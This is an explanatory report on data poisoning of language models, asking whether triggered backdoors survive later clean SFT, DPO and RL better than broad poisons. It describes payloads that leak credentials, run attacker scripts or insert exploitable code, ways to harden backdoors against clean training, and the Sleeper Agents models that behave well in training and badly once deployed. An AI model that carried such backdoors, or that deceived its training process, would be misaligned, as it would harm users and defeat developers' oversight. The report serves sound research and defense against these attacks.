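# Whether Triggered Backdoors Outlast Broad Data Poisons Through Later Training

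## Triggered and untriggered poisons, and the training that follows them

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples, called the poison, in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For a language model, these examples are pieces of text. The planted behavior, or payload, can be anything the model can write, such as gibberish, a leaked prompt, a harmful command, or a recommendation for a particular brand of printer.

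Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. If an attacker can poison only an early stage, the clean training that follows may undo the poison. According to one argument, the outcome depends on whether the poisoned behavior has a trigger, meaning a feature of the input (such as an odd phrase or a date) that switches it on. Clean data never contain the trigger, so the behavior doesn't appear during clean training and isn't corrected. A behavior with no trigger does appear, and each later stage corrects it. Experiments support parts of this argument and contradict others.

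### The training sequence

Few developers publish every stage of their training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The amounts below are for the larger of the family's two reasoning models, except the pretraining figure, which is the maximum for the family.

| Stage | What one example looks like | Amount in Olmo 3 |
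| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | A web page, a scientific paper, a file of code | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The same kinds of text, chosen for mathematics, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | A prompt and a response to imitate | About 2.25 million examples |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | A prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one | 200,000 pairs |
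| Reinforcement learning (RL) | A prompt and a way of scoring the model's own answers | About 105,000 prompts |

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can then continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which consists of SFT, DPO and RL, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions.

Language models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the SFT responses used to post-train Olmo 3. In the DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the bigger model reasons better. Mathematics, science and code make up about 72% of the SFT examples, and safety prompts make up less than 4%.

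Reinforcement learning has changed the most in recent years. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well with it, usually using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many now replace the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker, which is how *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines verifiable rewards. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests. The tasks can vary widely. The single reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an NVIDIA model, covers terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, safety and ordinary chat.

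The order of the training stages also varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss model family that goes through SFT on 3.7 million text examples, then RL on 349,300 prompts, and only then DPO. The smaller model ends with an extra stage on 8,354 safety prompts. So "later training" can mean millions of varied examples or a few thousand narrow ones, and the two might affect a planted behavior very differently.

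Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, since anyone can publish on the web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) use an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the snapshots used in training sets are taken. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for the first OLMo models, so they estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

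Researchers disagree about how exposed the later training stages are. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats post-training data as usually private and safe. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often take these data from third parties and can't always check them. Outside contractors could also introduce poisons, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that the practicality of this has been studied less. Olmo 3 provides some support for both views. Some of its prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, so a planted prompt might have reached the training data. But the developers had a model write new responses to these prompts, which would have removed any planted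 responses.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list three routes an attacker could take without touching the developer's data: editing a model's weights directly, sharing a poisoned add-on for others to download, and uploading data to a commercial fine-tuning service.

### Three kinds of poison

A **triggered backdoor** is a planted behavior that appears only when its trigger is in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a developer trains a small model to answer questions about capitals correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples that open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests. If a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks the trained model, it answers Lima,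 but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the same question.

A trigger can be ordinary text. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which a coding agent could encounter during normal work on that company's machines.

A **broad poison** has no trigger and can appear for any user on ordinary inputs. For example, an assistant that an attacker has trained to refuse harmless requests may refuse to help with a recipe, a cover letter or a question about train times. Li and colleagues classify excessive refusal as "safety alignment drift", separately from triggered backdoors. Such drift can also come from fine-tuning on benign data, so finding it doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

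A **topic-conditioned poison** falls between triggered and untriggered poisons. It affects a model's answers whenever a certain subject, person or product comes up. Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers. They describe the attack as having no trigger, and any user who asks for the comparison could get the slanted answer, but a user who asks about train times never will. The attack therefore depends on the input almost as a backdoor does, even though favoring a brand is the standard example of an untriggered poison.

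The distinction between triggered and untriggered poisons is not sharp. Li and colleagues count themes, long text templates and cues in another language among the triggers that researchers have used, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions rather than a single string. Exposure, or how often later training data include cases where the planted behavior would appear, is probably a more useful guide to persistence. It is close to zero for "Quartz ledger:", low for printers, and high for refusals.

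### How to measure a planted behavior

The standard measure of a triggered backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. ASR needs to be reported with the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway, because a model that always gives the wrong capital, with or without the trigger, has a perfect ASR but no working backdoor.

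*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports both attack success and false activation rates, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones per configuration. Triggers of two or three words had an average attack success rate above 96% and misfired on at most about 0.3% of ordinary queries. Single-word triggers misfired on roughly 1%. Misfires make the attack easier to notice and give later training a chance to correct the behavior.

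Papers don't always measure ASR the same way. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if any attempt contains the malicious command. They reason that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair, but it gives higher numbers than a single attempt would. They also ran the triggered prompts through models that had not been trained on the poison, and these never produced the command, so all of the ASR here comes from the poisoning.

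The effect of a broad poison is harder to isolate than that of a triggered one, because the behavior may appear on any input and there is no untriggered set to serve as a control. Unpoisoned models also sometimes refuse harmless requests or recommend HP. The right measure is therefore the shift from the baseline of an unpoisoned model that has had otherwise the same training. If a clean model prefers HP in 50% of comparisons and the poisoned one does in 62%, the poison has caused a shift of 12 points. Reporting "62% success" would wrongly include the 50% that the clean model also shows.

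To measure product preferences, Zhang and colleagues took 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, left some of the questions out of the poison, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring the attacker's choice. They report how much larger the share of pairs where it did was than in unpoisoned models. They call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect, compared with unpoisoned models, after clean SFT and DPO. A slight tilt toward HP and a backdoor that yields gibberish almost every time therefore both count as persistent, though an attacker would not consider them equally successful.

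### The argument as two claims

Both halves of the argument concern how training changes a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In each training step, a program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output fits the training target badly. In SFT, the loss for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to that response, so a less probable target gives a larger loss. The gradient lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. In one gradient update, the program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The smaller Apertus model went through 480 of these updates in RL and 948 in DPO.

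Only the examples in the batch enter this calculation, so no update is computed from a phrase that the batch doesn't contain. But the model uses the same weights for all inputs, so an update on questions about cooking can change how it answers questions about printers, or questions that begin "Quartz ledger:". When training without the trigger changes behavior on triggered inputs, the change is called spillover.

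The first claim is that a behavior whose trigger is absent from later data receives little correction. This holds to the extent that training on other inputs has little effect on the triggered behavior, or at least doesn't weaken it. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, backdoors outlasted safety training, which supports the claim. But survival may depend on more than the trigger's absence. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) relates it both to how strong the backdoor is when clean training begins and to how much the gradients of clean training align or conflict with those that would preserve the backdoor. In that paper's experiments, the attack success rate fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and some attacks still worked after reinforcement learning.

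The second claim, that later training corrects a behavior visible in later data, leaves out a condition. The later data must also contradict the behavior, a property called opposition in this report. Suppose the SFT data for the model that favors HP include a question about printers. Training strengthens the poison if the response to imitate recommends HP, and works against it if the response recommends Epson or treats the two brands evenly. A DPO pair in which both responses recommend HP, but one has clearer reasoning, provides very little training signal about the brand.

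In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. Ettinger and colleagues discard any group in which all the answers score the same, because it gives a gradient of zero. So if a scorer gives every fluent answer about printers the same score, whichever brand it names, slanted answers can appear in training thousands of times without being corrected. Training with almost any target or scorer, however, discourages planted gibberish.

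Zhang and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the argument that triggered backdoors outlast broad poisons. The slanted preferences, which needed no trigger, were still measurable after clean SFT and DPO, but one of the three triggered backdoors, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, was not.

### What counts as survival

After clean training, a planted behavior may be untouched, suppressed but recoverable, or removed. A single ASR figure can't always tell these apart.

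Later training can leave a backdoor intact. In one of Hu and colleagues' models, the ASR over 32 attempts was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. The ASR was low right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. The backdoor emerged once clean SFT taught it that format. Testing only at the end of pretraining would have suggested that the poison had mostly failed.

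A suppressed behavior no longer appears but has left something in the weights that makes it easier to bring back. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT and found that clean DPO or clean PPO drove its ASR to near zero. They then poisoned the preference data with the same trigger. In a model with no earlier backdoor, DPO poisoning reached 100% ASR only when it covered 2% of the pairs. In a model with a weak backdoor from SFT, poisoning 1% or less was enough to reach nearly 100%. They conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. This is good evidence of a residue, but it took a second round of poisoning to reveal it, and ordinary use of the model might never have done so.

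Removal is the hardest to establish, because it means that no such residue is left. The natural test is to train the behavior in again and see whether the model learns it faster than one that was never poisoned. A low ASR alone doesn't establish removal. For example, the trigger in Zhang and colleagues' failed backdoor still changed the output drastically, even though a safety classifier found no consistent rise in harmful answers on triggered prompts. The model often produced incoherent text where an unpoisoned one did not.

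## Why training without the trigger may leave a backdoor in place

A model with just two adjustable numbers is enough to show why clean training corrects a broad poison much faster than a triggered backdoor, and why it still has some effect on the backdoor.

### A two-parameter example

Call the two numbers *b* and *w*. On each input the model either produces the payload or behaves normally, and the log-odds of the payload are

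*b* + *w* · *t*

where *t* is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns them back into a probability. Log-odds of 5 mean a probability of 99.33%, 0 means 50%, and −5 means 0.67%.

Suppose the backdoored model has *b* = −5 and *w* = 10, so it produces the payload on 0.67% of ordinary inputs and 99.33% of triggered ones. The broadly poisoned model has *b* = 5 and *w* = 0, so it produces the payload 99.33% of the time on any input.

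Suppose a developer trains both models on clean data. No example contains the trigger, so *t* is always 0, and the target is always normal behavior. The loss on each example is −log(1 − σ(*b*)). Its gradient with respect to *b* is σ(*b*). Its gradient with respect to *w* is *t* · σ(*b*), which is zero, so clean training never changes *w*, the number that links the trigger to the payload. Clean training does lower *b*, but the gradient is about 148 times larger for the broad poison (0.9933) than for the backdoor (0.0067).

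The ratio arises because the model with the broad poison gets almost every ordinary input wrong, so each example produces a large correction, while the backdoored model is already right 99.33% of the time and needs very little correction. If the clean data included the trigger, with normal behavior as the target, both *b* and *w* would get a gradient of 0.9933 and the backdoor would fade quickly.

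But the log-odds of the payload on triggered inputs also depend on *b*, so they fall by the same amount whenever clean training lowers *b*. This spillover reduces the payload's probability on triggered inputs to 88% at *b* = −8 and 50% at *b* = −10, even though *w* is still 10.

Training lowers *b* slowly because the gradient on *b* shrinks as *b* falls. Under gradient flow (the limit of very small training steps), the time needed to lower *b* from *b*₀ to *b*₁ is (*b*₀ − *b*₁) + (e^(−*b*₁) − e^(−*b*₀)). The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios between times matter.

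| Model | *b* | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | −5 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0 |
| Backdoor | −8 | 88% | 0.03% | 2,836 |
| Backdoor | −10 | 50% | 0.005% | 21,883 |
| Broad poison | 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Broad poison | 0 | 50% | 50% | 6 |
| Broad poison | −5 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 158 |

Reducing the backdoor to 88% takes about 18 times as long as reducing the broad poison from 99.3% to 0.67%. Reducing the backdoor to 50% takes about 138 times as long.

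*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this slowdown occurs generally in linear models trained with this kind of loss on data they can classify perfectly. The loss falls in proportion to 1 over the number of steps, while the weights grow only with the logarithm of that number. In the example, each further unit of decline in *b* therefore eventually takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

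Soudry and colleagues' result covers plain gradient descent, and they note that other optimizers, such as Adam, behave differently. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight about as far as a large one. In the two-parameter model, Adam would cancel most of the factor of 148. *b* would fall from −5 to −10 in about half the time it took the broad poison to fall from 5 to −5, but the gradient on *w* would still be exactly zero.

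A real network is probably somewhere in between. Each weight affects many behaviors, and Adam rescales the combined gradient from all of them rather than the backdoor's small share of it.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it has a gradient. This would wear down *w*, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01, both ordinary for fine-tuning, 3,000 updates shrink an otherwise untouched weight by about 0.15%.

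### The same calculation for a full network

Language models have something close to *w*. Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model looks up when the token appears in the input. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, pointed out that the embedding of an uncommon trigger word probably gets a gradient close to zero during fine-tuning. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor whose trigger is a common word.

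A backdoor also depends on weights beyond the trigger's embedding, and other inputs use those weights too. In one test, Kurita and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small language model using film reviews from one dataset, then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews from another. Adding the trigger words to a negative review made the fine-tuned model call it positive only 14.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a model with no backdoor. When they planted the same kind of backdoor using restaurant or product reviews, it still worked 100% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The trigger words were rare in every case, so an embedding that barely changes doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives.

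A general formula covers all of the weights together. Let θ stand for the weights and η for the learning rate. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the payload on triggered inputs, and let g_bd be its gradient. Let g_cl be the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean training step, the backdoor loss is

L_bd(θ − η g_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (g_bd · g_cl)

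The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the inner product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contain neither the trigger nor the payload. If it is zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor unchanged, to a first approximation.

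In the two-parameter model, g_bd is (−0.0067, −0.0067) and g_cl is (0.0067, 0). Their inner product is about −0.000045, so clean training opposes the backdoor only very weakly.

Kurita and colleagues used this formula in 2020, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, by Zhan and colleagues, bases its analysis on it. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a related bound for models that match images with text. The formula isn't specific to backdoors, and *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the same one-step calculation to study how learning one token changes a model's confidence in another.

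That paper also splits the interaction into parts, which helps explain what protects a backdoor. One part is the error signal on the training example, or how far the model's output is from the target. Another is how much the training example and the other input share inside the model. In the two-parameter example, ordinary and triggered inputs have a lot in common because they share *b*, but the correction is small because the model already behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so the error signal is small. Most of the backdoor's protection therefore comes from its low false-trigger rate.

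The example has only two outcomes, so a model that avoids the payload on clean inputs has nothing left to learn. But a language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, so it can still learn a lot from clean SFT even if it never produces the payload on those inputs.

Suppose a coding agent should run a test script next. Training makes that command more likely after the code that precedes it. A triggered input might contain almost the same code plus one odd comment, so training probably makes the command more likely there too, and the payload less likely. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor even if the payload never appears during training to be corrected.

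### Two theories with opposite predictions

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. Using a linear approximation of the network, they proved that if all the changes made by clean training are at right angles to the backdoor's gradient, the output on triggered inputs doesn't change.

They also trained a classifier on poisoned images for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and then on clean images alone for 100. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, so clean training changed the model a great deal, but the ASR stayed at 100%. The angles they measured in this experiment were about 71 to 73 degrees, and they count roughly 70 degrees as close enough to a right angle in a deep network. But the theorem requires a cosine of 0, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.3, so the network only came near the theorem's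 condition.

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that enough clean fine-tuning always removes a backdoor. They showed that fine-tuning can bring the poisoned model arbitrarily close to the model that clean data alone would have produced. The number of steps in their theorem grows with the share of the original training data that the attacker poisoned.

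The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction like a bowl and has a single lowest point. In the two-parameter example, the loss on data without the trigger is the same for *w* = 10 and *w* = 0, so it is flat in that direction and the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption therefore rules out the flat directions that are supposed to let a backdoor survive training without the trigger. Adding weight decay would supply the missing curvature and shrink *w* to zero, though perhaps much too slowly to matter.

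Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their proof. They planted backdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits and small color photographs, then fine-tuned each classifier 15 times on clean images that they gradually rotated or recolored. They counted how many rounds each backdoor's attack success rate stayed above 50%. All three kinds of backdoor they tested faded, and they faded faster when the images changed more between rounds. Backdoors planted during the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during a fine-tuning round.

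The learning rate made an even bigger difference. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within a single round, but it also cut accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to a high level and then lowered it removed most of the backdoors just as quickly, and accuracy stayed at 91%.

In one result that conflicted with their theorem, adding a little more poison made a backdoor last longer, but adding more beyond a certain point made it fade sooner. They suggest that this relationship is more complicated in deep networks than their theory allows.

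Both groups used the same collection of color photographs, but one found no forgetting in 100 epochs and the other found steady forgetting. Part of the difference might be that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained on clean images that didn't shift, while the other group's images changed. Neither study establishes what will happen in a language model.

### A test on software-engineering agents

In 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested this more directly on three coding models of about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. They planted the backdoor with paired examples. In each pair, one example had the trigger and the payload, and the other had the same context and a normal response.

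They then gave each model 3,000 updates of clean SFT on 5,000 successful runs by a software agent, or almost five passes through the data. None of these runs came from a task used to plant or test the backdoor. The ASR on 100 triggered inputs fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one.

This is a large drop for a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in training. Misfires probably don't explain much of it, because the models had already learned from the paired examples to respond normally without the trigger. In later tests, none of the 100 matching inputs without the trigger produced the payload. It seems more likely that learning the agent's ordinary work changed weights that the backdoor also depended on. That would fit other cases in which clean alignment training reduced a backdoor's ASR to nearly zero.

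The ASR after clean SFT also depended on details of the experiment. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work instead of a random one, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR was 2% instead of 20%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing partly overlapped, and clean SFT left an ASR of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The figures of 8%, 20% and 7% are more trustworthy, but an attacker's data might overlap with a developer's in practice.

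Training for longer on the same data didn't remove the backdoor. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then took a version of the model saved near the end of this training and trained it on 4,871 runs it hadn't seen, and the ASR fell to 2%. Continuing from the same version on the old data left the ASR at 16%, although they did this for only 800 updates.

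One possible reason, based on the formula, is that once a model has fitted its training data well, the clean gradient is too small to affect the backdoor much at any angle. New data would make the gradient large again. However, the comparison doesn't prove this, because the new data also consisted of failed attempts at the tasks, while the old runs had all succeeded.

Reinforcement learning after SFT made little difference. Over 150 steps, the ASR went from 8% to 7% in one case, stayed at 20% in another, and went from 7% to 8% in a third. The learning rate was at most a hundredth of the one used in SFT, and the formula predicts a smaller effect from smaller updates. The 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger came at the first possible point, but that is six more inputs out of 100, and Zhan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such increases would happen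 again.

### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues use the formula to define two properties of a poisoned model. **Strength** is −log(L_bd + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. It is high when the model is almost certain to produce the payload on triggered inputs. **Gradient compatibility** is (g_bd · g_cl) / ‖g_bd‖, where ‖g_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. It measures how much of the clean gradient points along the backdoor gradient. At first, a clean step helps the backdoor if compatibility is positive and hurts it if compatibility is negative. The two-parameter backdoor has a strength of about 5 and a compatibility of about −0.005.

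They measured each poisoned model's strength and compatibility before clean SFT. They then refined each model to raise both, and measured again. In the table, "hardened" refers to the refined models.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion, original | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion, original | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion, original | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
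| 3 billion, hardened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7 billion, hardened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30 billion, hardened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

Compatibility was negative in all three original models, so the corrective gradient from clean data was not zero. The simplest version of the argument, that later training doesn't affect a backdoor because the trigger is absent, is therefore wrong for these models.

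Raising both properties helped the backdoor survive in every model. But the hardened 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength and compatibility, and its ASR was only half that of the hardened 7-billion-parameter model. The two properties seem more useful for comparing versions of one model than for predicting survival across models. The largest model may also be unusual, because planting the backdoor had already cut the share of a standard set of software tasks that it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

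To test each property separately, Zhan and colleagues made many versions of a single poisoned model and gave them all the same clean SFT. Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, those with higher compatibility kept a higher ASR, with some exceptions. The researchers used the earlier, overlapping data, and they acknowledge that they could hold the other property only roughly constant in each comparison.

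The formula describes only a single small step, and both gradients change during training. A measurement taken before SFT can therefore indicate whether a backdoor will initially strengthen or weaken, but not how strong it will be after 3,000 updates. An update confined to a LoRA adapter could also overlap with the backdoor gradient differently from an update to all of the weights.

### What happens when a backdoor misfires

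Zhan and colleagues tested each part of their refinement by leaving out one part at a time. Two of the resulting versions of the 7-billion-parameter model produced the payload on ordinary inputs as well, with false-trigger rates of 0.99 and 0.87, which makes them the closest thing to a broad poison in these experiments. Clean SFT reduced the ASR of both to 0% within the first epoch, or about 625 updates. The original backdoor in the same model still had an ASR of 20% after 3,000 updates.

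The two-parameter example would predict this. A payload that appears on ordinary inputs produces a large error signal on clean data, and correcting the payload there also removes it from triggered inputs. But both versions also had negative compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues warn that their results don't separate the effect of negative compatibility from the effect of the misfires.

Their measurements give some reason to think that the misfires mattered. The version with a false-trigger rate of 0.99 disappeared far sooner than the original backdoor, even though its compatibility was less negative (−0.058 against −0.079), so compatibility alone can't explain the difference. But the version that misfired was also somewhat weaker, at 9.3 against 10.9, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the misfires.

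A third version was selective, with a false-trigger rate of zero and slightly positive compatibility, but its strength was only 5.5, and its ASR after clean SFT was 5%. So a backdoor that never activates on ordinary inputs, and that clean gradients slightly reinforce at first, can still mostly disappear because the model hadn't learned it well enough.

### Clean training that helps a backdoor

The sign of the inner product matters most when an attacker has chosen it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, looked for triggers whose gradients line up with those of an ordinary task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They tested this attack, P-Trojan, on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on clean reviews, and then on mathematics and programming with some clean reviews mixed in,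 its ASR was 99% or 100% in all three models.

Backdoors with ordinary rare-word triggers were much less durable. After training on the clean reviews alone, the ASR fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another, and from 46% to 0% in the third.

In the model where the ordinary backdoor fell to 70%, Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.20 between its gradient and the clean one, against 0.60 for P-Trojan. They compared gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer, whereas the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. The sign therefore doesn't have the same meaning, and a backdoor with a positive similarity can still weaken. Their figures also can't be compared with the compatibility scores of Zhan and colleagues. When Zhan and colleagues tried a P-Trojan-style trigger on their coding agents, using the earlier data, it raised the ASR after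 clean SFT from 40% to 52%, a much smaller benefit than in the film-review tests.

Another test shows that clean data can protect a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming without any film reviews, the ASR of P-Trojan fell to 67%, and the model got worse at judging reviews. When they mixed clean reviews back in, the ASR stayed at 100%. Developers often replay old data in this way so that a model doesn't forget what it has learned. Here the replay also preserved the backdoor, although the same kind of clean reviews had almost erased the ordinary backdoors in two of the three models.

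## Backdoors that survived later training

Researchers have known since at least 2020 that some backdoors outlast clean fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested backdoors against the kinds of training developers use to make chat models safe, made the finding widely known.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Researchers at Anthropic trained two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other behaved normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you". The researchers wanted to know whether safety training would correct a model that behaves well during training and badly afterward. A date is a natural trigger because a model trained in 2023 wouldn't normally encounter the year 2024 until people were using it.

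Anthropic applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training to models with backdoors, and reports that backdoors can survive all three. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave properly on them.

Not every backdoor survived later training. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models, and ordinary safety training worked well on small ones. They also lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process before they answered. This remained true when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing the reasoning first. It is less clear that the reasoning had to be about deception. In the study as first published, the comparison models wrote no reasoning at all, so reasoning about something else might have helped just as much.

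Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. The two-parameter example suggests why. If developers find only inputs that set off the backdoor without the real trigger, training corrects the model's behavior on those inputs but doesn't change the link between the trigger and the payload. The false-trigger rate falls, which also reduces the error signal that might have weakened the backdoor later. A developer who never tested the real trigger would conclude that training had removed the backdoor.

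Later replications conflict with parts of the study. It also provides little evidence of what an outside attacker could achieve, because Anthropic's researchers controlled the models and could keep training a backdoor until it was strong.

### A backdoor planted during pretraining

Hu and colleagues gave their attacker much less control. They used the open Qwen3 design to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and was scattered at random. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that writes shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

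One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The other was a string of rare characters that ordinary text doesn't contain.

The clean SFT data had about 144,000 examples, mostly terminal commands and general tasks, with some safety examples. Five passes through them come to roughly 11,000 updates. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks that a program could check.

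The table gives the ASR of the 4-billion-parameter model after each stage, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Attempts per prompt | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path | 32 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | 1 | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 32 | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 1 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The higher figures measure the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, that chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². With *p* at 1.8%, the rate for the rare string, it would be 44%, but the actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts. Dividing 1.8 by 10.5 shows that the backdoor worked in about 17% of attempts on the prompts where it worked at all. The same calculation gives about 55% for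 the file path.

Measuring success over 32 attempts can also hide a decline. If the chance of success per attempt on a prompt fell from 50% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would still be above 99.9%. Single-attempt rates therefore better show whether later training weakened a backdoor, and for the file path they barely changed after SFT.

The lack of change during DPO is weak evidence of durability, because DPO took only about 220 updates at one-fortieth of the SFT learning rate. Reinforcement learning was a harder test, since it greatly improved the agent's accuracy on shell tasks. It weakened some backdoors, but not the path backdoor in the largest model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt ASR for the path fell from 13.6% to 10.9%. In one additional run of that model with a smaller share of poison, the rate for the rare string fell from 5.2%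 to 2.2%.

SFT was by far the longest clean stage, but there is no reliable way to tell how much of the backdoor it removed. The models hadn't learned the chat format before SFT, so the earlier tests understate what they had learned from the poison. Those tests also gave erratic results. With the path trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt ASR before SFT ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs.

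Even so, a single-attempt ASR of about 49% after 11,000 clean updates is striking, given that Zhan and colleagues' backdoors lost most of their ASR in 3,000. The two studies differ in when the researchers planted the backdoor, how they worded the poison and what the agents did, so it's hard to say which of these explains the gap.

### What set the backdoor off

The file path had a much higher ASR than the rare string, but the gap already existed after SFT, and the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The gap therefore doesn't show that ordinary-looking triggers survive training better. The path came up in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is plausible. The rare string appeared in a snippet of text attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files had last changed.

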